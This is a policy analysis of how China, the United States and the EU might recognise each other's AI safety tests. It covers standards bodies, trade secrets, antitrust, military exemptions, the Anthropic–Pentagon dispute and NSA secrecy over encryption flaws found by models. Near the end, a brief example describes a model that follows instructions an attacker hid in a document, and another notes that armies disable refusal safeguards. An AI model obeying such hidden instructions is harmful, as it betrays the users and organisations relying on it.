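Mutual recognition requires a result that one country can accept from another, but the three systems produce very different results. China gives a filing number to an AI service offered to the public. CAISI gives its findings to the developer and sometimes publishes an assessment. The AI Office can evaluate a frontier model to enforce the law, but it does not issue safety certificates. None of these rules requires any of the three governments to accept another's test of a frontier model.

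Some laws already have clauses that recognise foreign bodies or another government's rules in other cases. The AI Act lets foreign bodies certify high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU. California's emergency office may accept incident reports filed under a federal rule instead of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Lawmakers could use both clauses as models for recognising outside work while keeping their own requirements.

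The closest existing case is probably the certification of companies' procedures. A private certifier can check a company's management of AI against ISO/IEC 42001, and the American and Chinese bodies that supervise certifiers have both signed a general arrangement for recognising management certificates. A customer in Shanghai may therefore accept an American company's certificate. The certificate covers whether the company has a process for handling risks, but not what its model can do.

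Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, argue in *Pragmatic pluralism* that governments might accept different tests if they achieve the same purpose. They studied 327 policy documents from four groups: the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, the Southeast Asian association ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. The groups shared ten priorities, from education to climate policy, but pursued them differently. To reduce bias, for instance, APEC uses supervised trials of new rules, while the African Union promises datasets that represent Africans. The researchers call this "functional equivalence" and conclude that the function of rules matters more than their form.

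This argument is attractive for AI safety because nobody expects Beijing to copy the AI Act, but it rests on policy documents. These show what governments intend, and two rules with the same aim can work very differently. The study also leaves out the American, Chinese and European rulebooks, and none of its ten shared themes is about testing frontier models. Testers would have to measure whether those rulebooks are equivalent.

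Two countries deciding whether to accept each other's safety tests need to know how often each catches the models that the other considers dangerous, and they can't learn this from pass rates alone. Suppose each country tests the same 100 models and rejects ten. If they reject the same ten, either could accept the other's results and still allow the same models. If they reject ten different ones, and a pass in either country is enough for both markets, all 100 models could go on sale in both. The two countries would still agree on the 80 models that both accept, but if each had rejected ten at random, they would agree on about 82.

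Governments could measure this with open-weight models, including a few that researchers had deliberately made unsafe in known ways. Each country would run its own procedure on these models and publish only its verdicts, keeping its questions secret. If the Chinese and European procedures caught the same faults related to fraud and privacy, for example, the two sides could recognise each other's results for those subjects and keep separate tests for the rest.

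### Rivalry inside standards bodies

Governments compete within standards bodies, so a common standard may carry one side's advantage into every country's law. Cory's complaint about Chinese influence is relevant because the committee he criticised, TC260, wrote China's content tests. For its part, the United States told its agencies in its 2025 AI plan to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, according to China Focus, and NIST says CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network of institutes. China's attempt to impose its own Wi-Fi security standard gives both sides a reason for suspicion.

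No country, including the United States and China, can pass an ISO standard alone. Each participating country has one vote, and a draft normally needs two-thirds of participating countries' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. Rivals have also worked together in the AI committee, where an American organisation runs the secretariat and the first chair worked for Huawei when he took the post.

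Votes come late, though, and the people who write the drafts have more influence than those who only approve them. Poor countries often can't afford to send anyone. For this reason, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* for wider access to standards bodies. They also prefer many overlapping forums to one central authority, so that work can continue elsewhere if one forum fails. Overlapping forums would make it harder for a single country to control everything, but they would also favour governments with enough staff to attend all the meetings.

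A better protection is to standardise how tests are reported rather than how much danger is acceptable. If an international body decided how much hacking ability makes a model too dangerous, a country could gain a lot by influencing the number. It would gain much less by influencing a reporting standard. The report could state the exact version of the model, whether its safeguards were on, how many attempts the testers made, who translated the questions and how often human judges disagreed with the AI judge. The joint exercises showed that such details matter, and developers could disclose nearly all of them without revealing how they built the model. Each government could then interpret the results and apply its own limit.

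## Private, military and public AI systems

A standard test report helps only if the owner of the AI system fills it in. Companies build most frontier models and can withhold results as trade secrets. Most AI laws do not cover armed forces. Civilian public bodies, such as health services, usually have to answer to courts and parliaments, but they hold records that governments increasingly keep from foreign rivals.

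| Owner | What testers want from it | Usual reason for refusing | Who could overrule the refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | Models, test results, incident reports, logs | Trade secrets and competition law | A regulator with legal powers, such as the EU's AI Office |
| Armed forces or intelligence agency | Failures in classified use, knowledge of attacks | National security | Its own government, usually in secret |
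| Civilian public body | Official records, experience of using AI on citizens | Privacy and national advantage | Courts and parliaments |

A company, a hospital and an army can all run the same model weights, which makes private, public and military AI systems harder to regulate as separate categories.

### Trade secrets

The United States, China and the EU all belong to the World Trade Organization, whose agreement on intellectual property gives them nearly the same definition of a trade secret. The information must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and belong to someone who has taken reasonable steps to protect it. A developer can normally show such information to a tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement, but sending it to a foreign ministry that has not promised to keep it confidential is riskier.

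Under the agreement, a government that requires unpublished test data before it approves a new medicine or farm chemical must protect the data against unfair commercial use. It may disclose the data only if this is necessary to protect the public, or if it has made sure that competitors can't exploit them. A similar rule for AI evaluations would legally require the EU to protect Chinese developers' data and China to protect European developers' data.

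Such a promise would be harder to enforce for AI than for drugs. A drug maker that wants to profit from a rival's trial data usually has to rely on them in its own application for approval, so a regulator can see the misuse. An AI developer, however, can use a rival's test results to improve its model without telling anyone.

### The lawsuit over a slowdown

Competition law gives companies another reason not to share safety findings. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development in favour of stronger safety measures. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in a federal court in California.

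According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs, who want to represent paying subscribers across the United States, argue that consumers are harmed when rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition. To win, they will have to prove that the companies made such an agreement. Four executives praised the same idea on the same day, which is some evidence of an agreement, but supporting an essay is a much weaker commitment than promising to delay a product.

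Amodei had expected the problem, and in his essay he asked the US government to mediate between the companies "or at least enable" their discussions, and to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin.

The government has been unsympathetic. In September the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and permission to agree limits on development (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging", meaning that leading companies were trying to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some senators, however, tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence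 bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether competitors that slow down new AI capabilities for safety reasons need special protection. Most of the experts in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Their answer works better for sharing safety findings than for a slowdown. American courts are most suspicious of agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict what they sell. Courts usually weigh the harms and benefits of other cooperation, and two companies that warn each other about a way to bypass their safeguards have a good case. Guidance could reassure the companies' lawyers, but it doesn't bind the courts and wouldn't stop private customers from suing, as the subscribers did in September.

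Congress could go further without allowing a slowdown. In 2015 it exempted companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks.

The EU and China also have competition laws, so a warning from OpenAI to Moonshot might need approval from lawyers in the US, the EU and China. The three competition authorities could reduce the delay by publishing the same short list of subjects that competitors may always discuss, such as incidents and flaws in safeguards. They wouldn't have to reveal anything or agree about slowing AI development.

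### Government records for domestic developers

Public bodies hold some of the most useful data for building and testing medical AI, and all three blocs limit foreign access to it.

The US National Institutes of Health keeps large collections of genetic and health data that American researchers, including those at companies, can apply to use. Since April 2025 it has refused access to institutions in China and the five other countries covered by the Justice Department's data rule. British and Japanese institutions can still apply, so the policy excludes only rivals.

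**China** is stricter. Its 2019 regulations on human genetic resources support national collections for Chinese research, but bar foreign organisations, and institutions they control in China, from collecting or storing this material there. Foreigners can use it for research only with a Chinese partner and under official supervision.

From 2029, researchers and companies will be able to apply through the EU's European Health Data Space to use health records for purposes that include training and testing AI. Applicants from outside the EU will qualify only if their own country gives EU applicants comparable access. Under current policies, neither Chinese nor American applicants could be certain of meeting that condition.

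These restrictions also affect safety, because they make it harder to find out why a model fails. Suppose an American company trains a model on American records to predict who will develop heart disease, and a hospital in Shanghai wants to buy it. The hospital can test the model on its own patients. If the model does badly, Chinese researchers can't examine the American records to find out whether the fault lies in the data or the model, and the American company can't easily study the Chinese patients.

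The European system offers a partial solution, because applicants will work inside a secure computing environment and take away only results that contain no personal data, similar to how Dailymotion let researchers run code on its server. A government could offer a foreign tester this kind of access while still refusing to let a foreign developer train on the records. The government would have to keep trained models out of the results, because a model can retain much of what the records contain.

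Public bodies in the United States disclose more about their AI systems than companies usually do. Civilian agencies publish inventories of how they use AI, but these leave out national security systems.

### The military exemptions

The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Under Article 2(3), the exclusion applies whatever type of organisation uses the system, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an army. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers systems sold for both military and civilian purposes, and military systems that someone later puts to civilian use.

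The United States and the EU signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation that includes Britain and Turkey as well as the EU's members. Under Article 3, countries don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The article also excludes all matters "relating to national defence".

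The United States has separate rules for military AI. The White House's 2025 instructions on federal agencies' use of AI don't cover national security systems. A 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons called for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It required internal reviews of some weapons, but gave foreign governments no right to see the results.

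China similarly separates military from civilian rules. Article 54 of its Data Security Law leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The filing system for generative AI doesn't cover models the army uses internally.

Unsurprisingly, none of the three gives a rival any information about military AI. The exemptions are harder to defend when the military system is a slightly modified commercial model.

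### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Claude, Anthropic's commercial model, was already in Pentagon systems when Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how the military could use it. According to the summary of the court's opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. In February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, but Anthropic refused.

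In March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, with different results.

In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that her order permanently blocked the wider campaign, in which federal agencies were told to cut ties with the company and military contractors were told to stop even unrelated business with it. In September a federal appeals court in Washington, ruling two to one on a separate designation, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems, or having contractors use it there, was a security risk under a 2018 procurement law.

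Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the second case. It argues in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would grant it. He bases his prediction on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the government.

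The dispute over military use also bears on who controls safety information. A developer can enforce a ban on autonomous warfare only if it knows what the customer is doing, and it probably can't see much of what happens on classified networks. If Claude chose a wrong target in a military exercise, the Pentagon would know first and could classify the details. Anthropic might then be unable to warn its civilian customers, let alone a foreign institute, about a fault in the model weights they all share.

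Neither ruling deals with such a warning. Still, a company that has seen the government exclude a competitor over contract terms may hesitate to tell foreigners something the Pentagon would prefer to keep quiet. This is a guess about how lawyers will behave, and such hesitation would be less likely if the full court overturned the September ruling.

### The weaknesses in encryption

In the second half of 2026, the American government gained a say over findings from civilian research too. Anthropic and OpenAI each found flaws in some internet encryption while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so one company's software update can't remove them everywhere.

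Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the US government. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026), they described "close consultation on what to disclose and when". They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and don't affect post-quantum standards, the newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies also saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but urged everyone to upgrade.

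The National Security Agency (NSA) protects American government communications and breaks other countries' codes. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times reported that the agency had asked both companies to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. He writes that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work.

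Barrett (2026) reported on 8 December, in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, that the NSA was disputing the accounts of a pause. The companies' statement doesn't mention a pause.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, accepts secrecy about dangerous findings while people repair their systems, but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she writes that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside national borders or a handful of AI laboratories. Her company sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest, but her distinction is still useful. Keeping a method secret gives defenders time to make repairs, but halting research would also keep them from learning about the next weakness, which a rival may find first.

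How much time users have to change their encryption depends on how far behind the rival laboratories are. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, so they may need almost seven months from the date of their statement. Most hospitals and ministries will need longer. If a foreign laboratory could find the same weaknesses within six months, keeping them secret would not protect most users for long enough. A pause in California would not delay that laboratory unless it depended on stolen work.

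### Who decides what foreigners may know

In this case, two companies and the American government made the decision together, and no public rule governed it. In their statement, the companies do not mention reporting to any other government. Other countries received the remedy, because the post-quantum standards are public and anyone can adopt them without knowing what is wrong with the old encryption.

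That is better for Kenya than silence, but it doesn't tell a ministry with a small budget which systems to replace first. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST, which sets the civilian standards, named no affected algorithms. He says he understands that the experts who know are sworn to secrecy.

Outsiders have had to guess. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptographic library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out that someone may have found a way to use ordinary computers to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for encryption. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken". Cryptographers use that word even when nobody can yet carry out the attack in practice. Soghoian worries that the uncertainty will lead to rushed upgrades that take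 important systems offline.

An attack on these curves could also matter to China, because the Chinese encryption standard SM2 uses 256-bit elliptic curves too. If Valsorda is right, a detailed warning from Washington might help Chinese banks protect their customers, but it might also help Chinese intelligence read messages it recorded years ago. In the earlier game's terms, the safety benefit *s* and the competitive loss *c* would both be large. The NSA knows the most about *c* and is unlikely to underestimate it.

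The incident channel between the two governments wouldn't resolve this. A model that proves a theorem hasn't caused an accident, so the finding may not count as an incident.

The NSA's two jobs also mean that a foreign government can't tell whether the agency is keeping quiet to protect the public or to go on reading other people's messages. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and doubts that it applies to attacks on the mathematics of encryption. China's rules are no more reassuring. Companies that make network products must report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days, so the Chinese government would also normally hear about a flaw before anyone abroad.

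VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he approves of how the government handled encryption. If he is right, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, knows more about some civilian models than any civilian regulator does. The AI Office could demand test results for a released model and never learn that the NSA had been worried about an earlier version.

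### Human involvement in military decisions

The US and Chinese leaders have apparently agreed on one principle for military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that President Trump and President Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by superintelligence, the administration's term for AI. The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne relies on Bessent's account and quotes no Chinese official. Eight days later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

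China has supported human control in principle before. In a 2021 paper for United Nations weapons talks, it said that people should stay in control of military AI. In a 2022 paper, however, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as having features that included being impossible to switch off once launched. Hardly any real weapon would fit that description, so Beijing could endorse human involvement without giving up much.

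Bessent's descriptions differ in scope. The first covers "any" military decision, which would include an automatic system's decision to shoot down a drone. He then said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be "launched" without human involvement. Under the last version, an officer could approve an attack in the morning and leave AI to choose every target for the rest of the day.

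"Involved" is also vague. Suppose a system proposes 600 targets during a ten-hour shift and one officer has to approve each one. He has a minute per target, which is too little time to check where the information came from. The officer would be involved in all 600 decisions but might have meaningful control over very few.

The agreement would probably be hard for either side to verify. Seismometers could measure a nuclear test from a distance, but a missile launched by a machine looks the same from outside as one approved by an officer. A reaction within a fraction of a second would suggest that nobody had made the decision at that moment, but an officer could have given permission in advance.

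Sealed records might help a little after an accident. An army could publish a cryptographic commitment to its approval log every day and reveal the relevant entries if a dispute arose. This would prevent later changes to the log, but it wouldn't show whether a person had approved the strikes, because a program that approved every strike would leave the same record.

The understanding may still have some value. Like the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, it calls for something that each army's commanders probably want anyway, since few generals would like to lose control of their forces. Officers could also explain their procedures to each other and observe exercises, which would make some misunderstandings less likely. However, a government that expected to win a war by removing humans from its decisions would have little to fear from being caught.

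### Whether the exemptions make civil rules worthless

Critics can argue that the military exemptions defeat the purpose of civil rules, because the most dangerous uses of AI are military and the exemptions leave rules that cover chatbots but not weapons. Supporters of the rules can reply that armies often start from commercial models, so rules on those models affect both civil and military uses.

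The wording of the AI Act gives this reply some support. Article 2(3) excludes AI *systems*, while the duties on general-purpose AI apply to *models* that a developer puts on the European market. How much the civil rules cover depends on how the army gets its model:

| How the army gets its model | What the AI Act covers | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses the commercial version unchanged | The model's documentation, and its safety tests if it is among the most capable | How the army uses it and what goes wrong |
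| Has a commercial model retrained for military work | The original model | New abilities or faults from the retraining |
| Builds its own, or commissions one nobody else can buy | Nothing | Everything |

Suppose a model tends to follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. A civilian tester who discovers this protects both a hospital that uses the model to summarise letters and an army that uses it to summarise intelligence. But the tester would not discover that retraining had made the military version too likely to classify a lorry as a missile launcher.

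An army may also ask the developer to switch off safeguards that make the model refuse tasks the army needs done. Tests of the public version with those safeguards on would then be a poor guide to how the military version will behave. Tests with safeguards off, like those the British and American institutes ran on American models in July, are a better guide.

So the reply is right for unchanged commercial models and partly right for retrained ones, but it doesn't apply to models that governments build for themselves. It is also weaker outside Europe, because American federal testing is voluntary and Chinese filing rules mainly concern the content of public services. The civil rules are therefore useful, but a country could keep its most dangerous model outside all of them.

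An army could close part of this gap without revealing how it uses AI. If a developer had published a cryptographic commitment to the tested weights, the army could prove to an ally that its system ran on those weights. This would mainly help when allies operate together. It would not work for a retrained model, and a rival would learn which commercial model to study for weaknesses.

The critics overlook another danger that may be more serious for international safety. When a commercial model becomes useful for war or espionage, governments have a reason to control civilian findings about it too. The encryption weaknesses were found in tests of companies' unreleased models, yet an intelligence agency helped decide what to make public about them. A company may sell the same weights to civilian and military customers, whereas navigation satellites have separate signals for each. Even a carefully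 worded exemption for armed forces therefore can't keep military secrecy out of civilian testing.
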